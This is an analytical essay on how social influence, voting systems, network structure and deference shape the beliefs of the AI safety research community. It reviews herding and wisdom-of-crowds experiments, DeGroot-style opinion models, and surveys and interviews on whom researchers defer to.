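Copying can also help. Agranov and colleagues tested this with 606 participants from the University of California San Diego and Ohio State University. The main groups had eight members, who guessed the colour of an urn over 20 rounds. After each round they received new balls, each with a 60% chance of matching the urn's colour. In one version of the game, members saw everyone's balls. In another, they also saw everyone's earlier guesses, which added no information about the urn because members had already seen all the evidence behind them.

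People who saw others' guesses guessed correctly about 5% more often, although a perfect reasoner would have ignored those guesses. The guesses mattered most when the numbers of red and green balls were nearly equal. Participants then chose the majority colour 79% of the time if they could see the others' guesses and 73% of the time if they couldn't. When one colour was well ahead, they paid little attention to each other's guesses. Seeing the guesses probably helped because people make random mistakes in weighing the evidence, and knowing what seven others concluded helps to cancel those mistakes.

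Researchers who have all read the same paper are in a similar position. Comparing conclusions may help them catch an error, but it also makes the group look more certain. In the experiment, seeing others' guesses made the average majority about 10% larger, while accuracy rose by only 5%. An outsider who judged the quality of the evidence by the size of the majority would have overestimated the improvement in accuracy.

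Agranov and colleagues also tested groups whose members saw only their own balls and the others' guesses. These participants did better than people working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four, despite having twice as much evidence. When everybody could see all the balls, the larger groups did better than the smaller ones. The extra evidence helped only when the other members could examine it directly, which is a reason to care more about how many researchers publish their data and arguments than about how many state a conclusion.

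### Song charts and early votes

Websites usually show people a total rather than a sequence of choices, and the total often determines what they look at. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) examined this effect on a music site where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned each of the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

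All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so any difference between them had to come from chance and people's influence on each other. The hits differed from world to world. One song ranked 26th of 48 among visitors who chose without seeing download counts, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

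Salganik and colleagues ran the study in two versions. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. The second listed them from most to least downloaded. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the second version. Ranking the songs added no information about popularity beyond the counts, but it made the leading songs more prominent.

The same thing could happen with ideas in AI safety. If we could run the field's history eight times, the very bad ideas would probably fail each time, but different ideas among the merely plausible ones might become the best known. We have only one history, so we can't tell how much of an idea's popularity comes from a lucky start.

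*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can overtake one that gained an early lead by luck. If enough people choose what they think is best over what is popular, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option gradually catches up. This requires people who have looked at both options, and many forum readers may never open a post with a low score.

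*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on comment voting, a setting closer to the forums where AI safety researchers argue. Over five months, a social news site randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote, or neither. The upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Because the assignment was random, better comments cannot explain the higher scores.

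Downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but other readers responded with extra upvotes, and the scores recovered. Early luck therefore tended to inflate scores. Muchnik and colleagues found this inflation in politics, culture and society, and business, but could not detect it in economics, information technology or general news. Discussions of AI safety touch on several of these subjects, so we can't tell from the experiment how strong the effect would be there.

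### When estimates converge

Votes and guesses about urns allow only a few answers, but people estimating a number can move part of the way towards each other's estimates. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the group more accurate.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as the length of a border or the number of crimes in a year. The students earned money for accuracy and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw either nothing, the average of their group's estimates, or every estimate in the group. With either kind of information, the estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole didn't become significantly more accurate.

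For example, suppose that five people estimate 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and the truth is 450. If everyone moves halfway to the average of 300, the estimates become 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400. The average hasn't changed, so it is no more accurate, but the truth now lies outside the range of estimates. A minister who consulted the five before they talked would know that 450 was possible, but if she consulted them afterwards, she would see closer agreement and probably conclude that it wasn't.

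Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that seeing others' estimates can make a group more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed those who could see others' estimates in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, all participants had the same number of neighbours and saw the average of those neighbours' estimates before revising their own. The estimates converged, as they had in Zurich, but the group average also moved closer to the truth.

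The estimates improved because the people who started closest to the truth revised their answers least. In the example with five people, suppose that those who said 400 and 500 keep their estimates, since they know something about the subject, and the other three move halfway to the average. The estimates become 200, 250, 300, 400 and 500, and their average rises from 300 to 330, which is closer to 450. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to everybody else, the result depended mainly on whether that person's first estimate pulled the group in the right direction.

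The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that sharing answers narrows their range, and the Zurich study had only 12 groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. But the gain that Becker and colleagues found depends on the more accurate people holding on to their views, which may not happen elsewhere. It seems plausible for questions about everyday quantities, where people who know the subject can usually tell that they do, but much less certain for questions about systems that don't exist yet. If the most stubborn AI safety researchers are no more accurate than the others, discussion will bring opinions together without improving them, and if they are less accurate, discussion will make the average worse.

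### Votes on the three forums

LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum show readers other people's votes and use them to decide what readers see first. Members earn points called karma when others vote for their posts and comments. An ordinary vote on LessWrong is worth one point, or two if the voter has enough karma. A strong vote is worth more the more karma the voter has, up to 16 points, so one strong vote from a veteran can outweigh several ordinary votes from newcomers. The EA Forum uses a similar system. A new post on LessWrong also starts with its author's strong upvote, so a well-known author's post has a higher score before anyone else has read it.

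LessWrong's default front-page list ranks posts by karma, discounted as they get older. Early votes are especially important because they keep a post near the top while many people are still visiting, and a post without them may disappear before many people have read it. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate score based on its own members' votes, weighted by the karma they have earned there. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where a wider group votes on them.

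In the cascade model, a strong upvote from a veteran resembles an early choice by a leading voice, but the sites don't show who cast it. Readers see the total score and can look up the number of votes, so they can work out that some votes were strong. They can't tell whether those votes came from experts on the question or from popular writers on other subjects.

A high karma score can mean that readers agreed with a comment or that they found it useful despite disagreeing. LessWrong therefore lets readers vote on agreement separately, and these votes don't affect the comment's position or its author's karma. The EA Forum also has separate agreement votes for comments. Agreement scores are a better guide to opinion than karma, but they don't count all voters equally, because LessWrong weights agreement votes by the voter's karma too. They also don't show whether a voter had checked the argument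 or simply trusted the author.

A LessWrong exchange in November 2025 illustrates how an early vote might matter. A comment by Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, had 31 karma from 15 votes, and another reader took this as a sign that people found it valuable. Dai warned against reading too much into the score. He explained that a strong upvote at or near the start had put the comment in the "Popular Comments" section of the front page, where people may have voted for it without following the discussion it came from. He added that he was probably the only person who could point this out, because he had seen the vote arrive and the comment move to the front page.

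Dai's account fits the second version of the music experiment, in which the list made popular songs more prominent. But this is a single case, and he said only that the later votes may have come about this way. The comment might have done just as well without the early vote. Testing this would require giving early upvotes to randomly chosen comments and comparing them with the rest, as Muchnik and colleagues did.

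No one seems to have published such an experiment on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, so we don't know how much an early vote raises a final score there, or whether weighting votes by karma makes the effect larger or smaller. Weighting could make it smaller if veterans are better at spotting good work and less influenced by existing scores. The forums' readers may resist the influence because many of them know about cascades and herding, but nobody has tested that either. We also don't know whether separate agreement votes stop people from giving karma to conclusions they already like.

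Even a large effect on scores would not show that votes change what researchers believe, since someone can upvote a post because it is already popular and forget it the next day. A post that stays on the front page by luck may persuade people through its arguments, which isn't deference. But its readers may still end up agreeing because they all read the same few posts and missed better objections further down the list.

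## How a few people come to carry most of a network's weight

In most of the urn experiments, each person made one guess per round and could not discuss it, but colleagues in a research field discuss the same questions for years. They can also tell each other exactly how confident they are, which would prevent a cascade among perfect reasoners. Even so, a long conversation can end with everyone holding roughly the opinion one person started with.

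The usual model of such a conversation was published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974. Everyone starts with a numerical opinion, such as the probability that a safety technique will keep working. In each round, everyone replaces their number with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, which may include their own. Each person's weights add up to one and never change. If everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one person gives some weight to her own opinion, the opinions converge to a single number. This number is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and a person's influence weight is the weight her starting opinion gets in that average.

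### Eleven people, one leader

In a hypothetical network, a leader has ten followers. Each follower puts a weight of 0.5 on the leader's opinion and 0.5 on her own. The leader puts 0.9 on his own opinion and 0.01 on each follower's. He starts by thinking the technique has an 80% chance of working, and all the followers start at 20%.

| Round | Leader's opinion | Each follower's opinion |
|---|---|---|
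| Start | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62% |
| 3 | 70.6% | 66.8% |
| 5 | 70.1% | 69.5% |
| Eventually | 70% | 70% |

The simple average of the eleven starting opinions is about 25%, but the group settles on 70%.

We can find the influence weights without running the conversation. A person gets her influence from those who listen to her, so her influence weight is the sum of her listeners' influence weights, each multiplied by the weight that the listener puts on her opinion. The leader is one of his own listeners. If L is his influence weight and F is each follower's, then

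L = 0.9L + 10 × 0.5F

This gives L = 50F. The influence weights add up to one, so L + 10F = 1, which makes F 1/60 and L 5/6. The consensus is therefore 5/6 of 80% plus 10/60 of 20%, which is 70%. For a larger network, the same rule gives one equation per person. In matrix notation, these equations are s = sT, where T lists the weight each person puts on each other person and s lists the influence weights. Google's PageRank uses a similar calculation to rank web pages.

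If the starting opinions are independent and equally noisy, the variance of this consensus (its average squared error) is the variance of one opinion multiplied by the sum of the squared influence weights, which is (5/6)² + 10 × (1/60)², or 0.697. A simple average of k independent opinions has 1/k times the variance of one, so the consensus is as accurate as an average of 1/0.697, or about 1.4, opinions. It would be even less accurate if the starting opinions were correlated, for example because everyone had read the same paper.

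More followers hardly help. With 599 followers who behave in the same way, and a leader who divides the same total weight of 0.1 among them, he still has 5/6 of the influence and the consensus of 600 people is still worth about 1.4 opinions. It helps much more if the leader listens to the ten he has:

| Total weight the leader puts on his ten followers | Leader's influence weight | Independent opinions the consensus is worth |
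|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 33% | 6.4 |

A leader who drops his own opinion and adopts the average of his followers' opinions still keeps a third of the influence, because his followers heard his starting opinion before he dropped it.

The followers also do not have to trust the leader very much. If each puts a weight of only 0.05 on his opinion, and he puts a total of 0.01 on theirs, his influence weight is again 5/6, because it depends only on the ratio between those two numbers. The gap between his opinion and theirs then closes by 6% a round. No single conversation would change a follower's mind much, but she would still end up close to where he began.

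### When a large network reaches the truth

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows when a very large group that talks in this way will find the truth. The paper assumes that starting opinions are independent and right on average, and that nobody starts with almost perfect information. Under these assumptions, the group reaches the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Otherwise one person's error stays in the consensus however many others join, as it does with the leader who keeps 5/6 of the influence.

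Popularity matters less when attention is mutual. If people listen to everyone who listens to them, and weight all their contacts equally, a person's influence weight is her number of contacts divided by the group's total. In a field of 600 people where one has 200 contacts and the others have ten each, the popular person's weight is only about 3%, and the consensus is worth about 380 independent opinions. Attention would have to be much more one-sided to bring that number down to 1.4.

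A small group can cause the same problem as a single leader. Golub and Jackson prove that a growing network will not reliably reach the truth if everyone in it keeps giving at least a fixed share of their attention, directly or through others, to a group that stays small.

The size of a person's audience can be a poor guide to her influence. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people in which each listens mostly to the person in front. If everyone gives a weight of 0.9 to the person in front and 0.1 to the person behind, and the first person gives 0.9 to her own opinion, her influence weight is about 89%, even though only one other person listens to her directly. A researcher whom few people read could be just as influential if a popular writer relied on her.

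Golub and Jackson rule out such cases with two conditions that together guarantee success. No small group may receive vastly more attention than it gives to the rest, and no small group may ignore nearly everyone outside it. How quickly people agree does not show whether they will succeed, because a group whose members all weight each other equally agrees after one round, and so does a group whose members all copy one person.

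Newcomers make these conditions less reassuring, because many of them start with no opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, extends the DeGroot model to cover this case. In the extended model, a person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear about the matter through her. For example, a network might have a hundred people with equally many contacts, only two of whom have any evidence. If ninety of the others first hear about the question from one of those two and eight from the other, the first one's evidence gets about 91% of the weight in the consensus. According to the paper's 2016 draft, a network that satisfies Golub and Jackson's condition may therefore still fail to use all the evidence its members have. A mentor who introduces many newcomers to a question could have this kind of influence even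 if no one regards him as an authority on it.

### How much better the leader has to be

Concentrated influence is not always bad. Golub and Jackson make an exception for opinion leaders whose information outweighs everyone else's, but that exception is hard to meet in the eleven-person example. Suppose each follower's starting opinion has a variance of 1 and the leader's has a variance of v. The variance of the network's consensus is then 25v/36 + 1/360, while the variance of a simple average of all eleven opinions is (v + 10)/121. The two are equal when v is about 0.116. The network therefore does better than a simple average only if the leader's opinion is worth at least 8.6 followers' opinions, which means the leader's typical error is about a third of a follower's or less.

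| Leader's typical error, compared with a follower's | Followers' opinions his opinion is worth | Followers' opinions the consensus is worth | Followers' opinions a simple average is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1.4 | 11 |
| Half | 4 | 5.7 | 11.8 |
| A third | 9 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| A fifth | 25 | 32.7 | 12.1 |
| About a seventh | 50 | 60 | 12.1 |

The most accurate average weights each opinion by its precision. The leader's opinion has a weight of 5/6 and each follower's has 1/60, so his influence is right if his opinion is exactly 50 times as precise as each of theirs. If it is more precise than that, the followers should give it more weight than they do.

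The leader needs a bigger advantage in a bigger group, because the simple average he has to beat is more accurate. With 599 followers, his opinion would have to be worth about 430 of theirs, so his typical error could be at most about a twentieth of theirs. This assumes the followers' errors are independent. If newcomers tend to share the same misunderstandings, averaging their opinions removes less of the error, and a leader who has outgrown those misunderstandings needs a smaller advantage to justify his influence.

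A follower is more accurate in the network than alone unless the leader's typical error is more than about 20% larger than hers. So if she cares only about her own accuracy, listening to him can be sensible even when it is bad for the group.

### Hearing the same evidence again

Averaging opinions once is sensible. If the opinions are independent and their errors follow a bell curve, a careful reasoner would also take an average, giving more weight to the more reliable opinions. The problem arises when people average again with the same weights. In the second round of the example, the leader hears ten followers say 50%, but half the weight in each of those opinions comes from the 80% he gave them in the first round, so he is treating his own opinion as new information.

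DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for repetition. The bias makes a person's influence depend on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is. They also show that it causes opinions on many separate issues to line up along a single spectrum, like the one between left and right. If this happened in AI safety, a researcher's view on how soon very capable systems will arrive might predict her view on which alignment methods are promising, even if the evidence on the two questions had little in common. If two researchers then agreed on five such questions, that would be closer to one agreement than to five separate ones.

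Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) think it unrealistic to expect people to fully discount repeated evidence. Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which people struggled with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin, even though the networks had only three members. But the DeGroot model probably exaggerates the problem, because its weights never change. Real people may learn to ignore colleagues who never listen, and Golub and Jackson suggest that a group whose members did so could learn quite well.

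#### Growing confident in an error

Eyster and Rabin (2010) study a version of the mistake in which people speak one after another, as they do in a cascade, but announce their exact probabilities. Everyone assumes that each earlier speaker was reporting only her own private evidence. The third person therefore counts the first person's evidence twice, once from the first person and once as part of what the second person says. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. Eyster and Rabin call this naive herding.

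Suppose six researchers run experiments of varying strength, and each result happens to be 70% reliable. The first two indicate that a technique will keep working, and the other four indicate that it won't.

| Researcher | Her experiment | Probability of yes if everyone reasons correctly | Probability of yes if everyone is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Yes | 84.5% | 84.5% |
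| 3 | No | 70% | 84.5% |
| 4 | No | 50% | 96.7% |
| 5 | No | 30% | 99.9% |
| 6 | No | 15.5% | 99.9999% |

Every naive researcher after the second has evidence against the technique, and the group becomes more certain of it all the same.

In Eyster and Rabin's main simulation, private evidence ranges from worthless to almost conclusive. Perfect reasoners would eventually find the truth, but about 11% of groups of naive reasoners become completely confident in the wrong answer. By the tenth person, about 11% of naive reasoners give the true answer a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of perfect reasoners.

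This failure differs from a cascade, in which people know their evidence is weak. Eyster and Rabin show that perfect reasoners who begin with even odds can be 99% sure of the wrong answer at most about 1% of the time, whatever they can observe about each other. So if a whole field turned out to be very confident and wrong, perfectly rational imitation would be an unlikely explanation.

Naive herds are also harder to break. A modest public result can end a cascade, but it would barely change the sixth naive researcher's odds of about 770,000 to 1. Contrary evidence therefore won't always show an outsider that researchers agree because they copied one another.

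Naive people can even do worse together than alone. Eyster and Rabin imagine three people who take turns speaking forever, each getting new private evidence every time. Any of them would eventually learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but if they listen naively, all three may become certain of the wrong answer.

Participants in urn experiments usually gave others' choices too little weight, which seems to contradict Eyster and Rabin's model. Eyster and Rabin reply that how people weigh their own evidence against other people's matters less in the long run than how they weigh those other people against each other. Someone can underrate her colleagues as a group and still give far too much weight to whoever spoke first. Eyster and Rabin admit that their model is extreme and omits other mistakes people make. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*,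 found a gap in their proof that naive groups always become completely certain of one answer or the other, and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

### Dropping a good idea too early

A group can also go wrong when its members share their evidence and reason correctly about it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a computer model in which researchers choose between two methods. They know that the old method works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%, and they start with different levels of confidence about which is right. In each round, every researcher runs a thousand trials of the method she thinks is better, then updates her belief using her own results and those of her contacts.

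The methods are so similar that chance plays a large part. Although the new method is better, it will succeed less than half the time in about 46% of thousand-trial experiments. If everyone sees a run of unlucky results at once, they may all go back to the old method. They already know how well it works, so they learn nothing more from using it and don't discover their mistake.

In a ring, where each researcher hears only from her two neighbours, some people miss the unlucky results and go on testing the new method. Their later results can persuade the others to try it again. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method. Researchers now call this the Zollman effect.

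Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, added that extreme starting beliefs can also keep researchers from abandoning a new method, because those beliefs take longer to change. But if researchers both hold extreme beliefs and see little of each other's work, they may never agree.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with many other settings and found the effect only on hard problems, where there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the two methods are almost equally good. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. At that success rate, a thousand trials produce fewer than 500 successes only about 5% of the time.

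Larger groups gained little from isolation even when the methods were as close as in Zollman's original model. When a hundred researchers all shared their results, they found the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. A hundred researchers arranged in a ring always found it but took 1,977 rounds on average.

Some of AI safety may meet the conditions for the effect, because only a handful of people may work on a particular agenda, and they have little evidence about how it would perform on systems more capable than people. But nobody has measured whether a real research field behaves like the model, and Rosenstock and colleagues think their results should make us less worried about the effect in general. They also cite work by Holman and Bruner showing that well-connected groups do better when some members only want to win the others over to their own view. This matters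 in a field where companies report on the safety of their own products.

Researchers can get the benefit of the ring without hiding results from each other. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reviews many methods for helping groups solve problems and argues that they work by keeping several possible solutions under consideration for longer. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that some researchers keep testing an idea after it becomes unpopular, and that the field set a standard for how much data it needs before accepting or rejecting an idea. Either practice would slow the field down if the popular idea was right, and *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) warns that methods of preserving diversity can delay agreement on a theory that works.

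## Whom AI safety researchers defer to

We could calculate influence weights for the whole field, as we did for the leader and his ten followers, if we knew how much weight each AI safety researcher gives to each of the others. Nobody seems to have published such data. The closest is a small 2022 survey about a single question. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews, personal accounts, opinion surveys and studies of who writes papers with whom, none of which measures deference directly.

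### The 2022 survey about timelines

People in AI safety often ask each other about their timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach some milestone, such as being able to do most human jobs. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of those with an answer had formed an independent impression. Clarke worried that everyone was treating everyone else's number as independent evidence when all the numbers came from the same ten or so people, which would make the whole community overconfident.

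The same month, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong filled in a survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines, published in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023). Respondents ranked the three sources they deferred to most, and could include their own inside view. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and had written a long report forecasting when AI would transform the world. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center; Eliezer Yudkowsky; and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Each of these four came up at least about twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for first place, two for second and one for third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

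Clarke also counted the answers by cluster, grouping Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Yudkowsky shared a cluster with MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, and Kokotajlo was in a cluster of his own. A respondent could therefore have filled all three places with Cotra, Karnofsky and Cotra's report while relying largely on one line of reasoning. Clarke acknowledged that other groupings were possible. A shared argument also doesn't prove that one member of a cluster copied another, since two forecasters may each have checked the same method and found it convincing.

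Anyone could answer the survey, so its 91 respondents probably don't represent forum users, let alone AI safety researchers. Respondents also ranked their sources without saying how much weight they gave each one. Someone who gave 90% of the weight to her own view and 5% to each of two other people could submit the same answer as someone who weighted all three equally. Even small weights could matter, as they did for the leader whose followers gave him a weight of only 0.05, so someone who truthfully put herself first might still end up with Cotra's timelines after enough conversations.

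Deference can also be indirect. One commenter on the results suggested that some of the less popular sources probably deferred to the more popular ones. If so, opinion was more concentrated than the survey shows.

The answer "myself" is the hardest to interpret. Clarke pointed out that the survey did not define how much people must check a borrowed view before it counts as an independent impression, so respondents may have used different standards. Commenters added that people in this community admire those who have an inside view, which gives respondents a reason to claim one. Anonymity might not help, because people may not want to admit to themselves that they lack one. One commenter suggested that the survey showed only whom people claim to defer to.

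One LessWrong user who had taken part couldn't remember whether they had answered "inside view", but thought they might have been too eager to say so at the time. They really had confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had largely shaped even the views they thought were their own.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, and the answers would probably be different now. Cotra has since written that on timelines she defers heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and other engineers at Redwood Research and METR because, she says, they understand the main arguments as deeply as she does and have much more practical experience with the most capable AI systems. That is a good reason, but anyone who still defers to Cotra on timelines is now largely deferring to those engineers, perhaps without knowing it.

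A contributor to the EA Forum discussion *Broad timelines* usually states probabilities closer to their own view than to the one they hold after deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". They admit that the two views are hard to separate, since their own came partly from talking to many other people.

Researchers may defer less on other questions than they do on AI timelines. A date is easy to remember and repeat, and few people have time to build their own forecasting model. Researchers who work on an alignment technique every day have far more chance to test others' beliefs about it.

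### Seventeen interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding as far as possible, without deferring to others. Asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, eight of the 17 said it was too insular, and four said its members did not think enough for themselves. The interviewer did not raise every theme with everyone, so these counts are minimums, and we can't infer that the other 13 thought there was enough independent thinking.

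The four who complained of too little independent thought said that some people were too willing to adopt the views of members of a small elite, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Nick Bostrom. Alex Turner was concerned about "hero worship". Jamie Bernardi found the dependence on a few people's judgment more worrying now that AI safety has a major voice in policy. Ole Jorgensen thought that many people probably defer without realising it. If he is right, asking people in a survey whom they defer to will miss some of their deference.

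Insularity is a different problem from deference. Members of an insular community may all think for themselves, but they are more likely to have read the same things and so to have missed the same objections. Of the eight who mentioned insularity, two said the community had been too quick to dismiss people working on AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, two thought it undervalued other disciplines, and two objected to its jargon.

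The interviewer chose people partly for seniority and for diversity of opinion and background, and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it. All the interviewees took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

Even so, they disagreed about a good deal:

| Question | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI be much like today's language models? | 7 roughly yes | 4 roughly no |
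| Is takeover by a misaligned AI the way a catastrophe would happen? | 7 yes, to some degree | 2 no |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 likely | 1 unlikely |
| Is it a good idea to campaign for a pause in AI development? | 1 yes | 3 no |

The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard views, and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think. This is evidence that researchers don't all follow the same leader. But each side of a question could have its own leading voice, so people who agree may not have reached their opinions independently. The interviews also predate the release of many of the systems that researchers now argue about, so some of these opinions have probably changed.

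### Informal leaders in 2026

An essay posted on LessWrong in 2026 gives a more recent picture of influence in the field. Its author has spent a lot of time both inside and outside one of the circles it describes. People once followed the essays of Karnofsky or Yudkowsky, the author writes, but AI safety and effective altruism no longer have leaders whom everyone recognises. Three informal centres of influence have taken their place:

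- Coefficient Giving, because it supplies more than half of the funding.
- Anthropic, whose public statements affect what many people think about AI safety. The research it does or endorses becomes popular, and its staff's short timelines are very influential. Working there, or turning down a job offer to work on something else, gives a person credibility.
- The network around Constellation, a research centre that began as a group of friends sharing an office. It includes people from Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, and seems to decide much of what is fashionable and whom others take seriously.

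The author objects that nobody appointed these people, so the community can't hold them to account or take away their influence, and recommends formal leadership instead. The author does not accuse them of plotting, and credits them with good research and sound judgment.

The essay gives one insider's impression, without any counts. Much of the influence it describes isn't deference. Research from Anthropic may become popular because readers check it and find it useful, and a grant can determine what someone works on without changing what they believe. The remark about short timelines comes closest to describing deference, but people outside Anthropic may have shortened their timelines independently because they used the same new models.

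The essay names mainly organisations, while respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey mostly named individuals. Influence may have moved from well-known writers to institutions, but the two sources don't prove it, because the survey covered only timelines and the essay is about influence in general.

Others say the field has no common opinion to follow. A reader of the essay replied that the field was too divided for shared leadership, and asked whether people who want to pause or ban AI belong to the same community as those trying to align it.

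#### A survey of leaders

A survey from February 2026 shows wide disagreement among people who work on existential risk. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting in the field, answered questions about AI beforehand, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. Their estimates of the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and the middle half between 14% and 50%. The estimates would have been much closer together if everyone had copied one leading voice.

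They agreed more about timelines. When asked for the year by which there was an even chance that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, the middle half answered between 2031 and 2036. A commenter compared this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The middle half of those researchers' median dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120, by the commenter's reading of a chart. The two surveys used different definitions and took place more than two years apart. People who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to work on its risks. So the closer agreement at the summit might come from selection, newer evidence or copying, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

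The attendees also largely agreed about priorities, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of that group, and then presented the poll as agreement among the field's leaders. He guessed that the group's ideas made up about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon replaced the initial recommendations, that some recommended memos got fewer votes than others, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any of them.

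The organiser didn't have full data on the timing, so the dispute remains open. Selection and copying are separate explanations for the agreement. If the organisers mostly invited people who already worried about power grabs, 43 people could have reached that view independently, and their agreement would still be weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

#### What researchers think their colleagues believe

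AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that the roughly 125 alignment researchers surveyed generally didn't believe that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered enough of the plausible approaches. They accurately predicted how promising the research community as a whole considered various technical directions.

This accuracy shows that researchers know what their colleagues think, which they must know to defer to a prevailing opinion. It also counts against widespread hidden dissent. If many researchers concealed private doubts about a popular direction, their colleagues would overestimate its support, and an anonymous survey would reveal the gap. The result therefore fits sincere agreement, whether copied or independent, better than it fits people saying things they don't believe.

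### How opinions reach newcomers

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines four ways in which ideas develop and spread in the field: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that young researchers can train, get funding, and publish their work inside the field. A doctoral student in an ordinary university department usually has to satisfy some examiners who don't share her supervisor's assumptions, but a newcomer who stays inside AI safety may not meet such people unless she looks for them.

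Mentoring programmes such as MATS are probably an important route for opinions to spread, because a newcomer may first hear about a question from her mentor and adopt his answer. Suppose ten mentors each take on six newcomers who have no opinion about whether a certain technique will work on more capable systems. If the newcomers adopt their mentors' opinions, the 70 people hold at most ten independent judgments. If eight of the mentors took their opinion from the same senior colleague, the 70 people hold at most three.

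Real mentoring should do better than this, because mentors also teach reasons and methods. A newcomer who repeats her mentor's experiment and gets the same result has evidence of her own. Mentors and newcomers may also agree before the mentoring starts, since people tend to apply to mentors whose work they already find convincing, and mentors tend to choose applicants who understand their approach. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of newcomers' opinions before and after such a programme, so we don't know how much mentors change those opinions.

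Shared offices and private conversations are harder to study. The LessWrong essay describes how much information and influence people in the Constellation network gain by talking to the right person at lunch or on the way to the elevators. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and coworking spaces. Two researchers who write separate posts may have heard the same argument in the same conversation, and a reader would have no way of knowing.

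#### Jobs, grants and silence

Employers and funders can affect what people say as well as what they believe. One critic has claimed on LessWrong that people who wanted long-term support from Open Philanthropy had to avoid controversial statements and anything that might strain its relationships. The critic said the organisation would never state these conditions, but people who didn't meet them would get less and less funding. This is one person's allegation, and a funder can have many other reasons for ending a grant. If it is true, grantees' silence would make the field look more united than it is, even if none of them had changed their minds.

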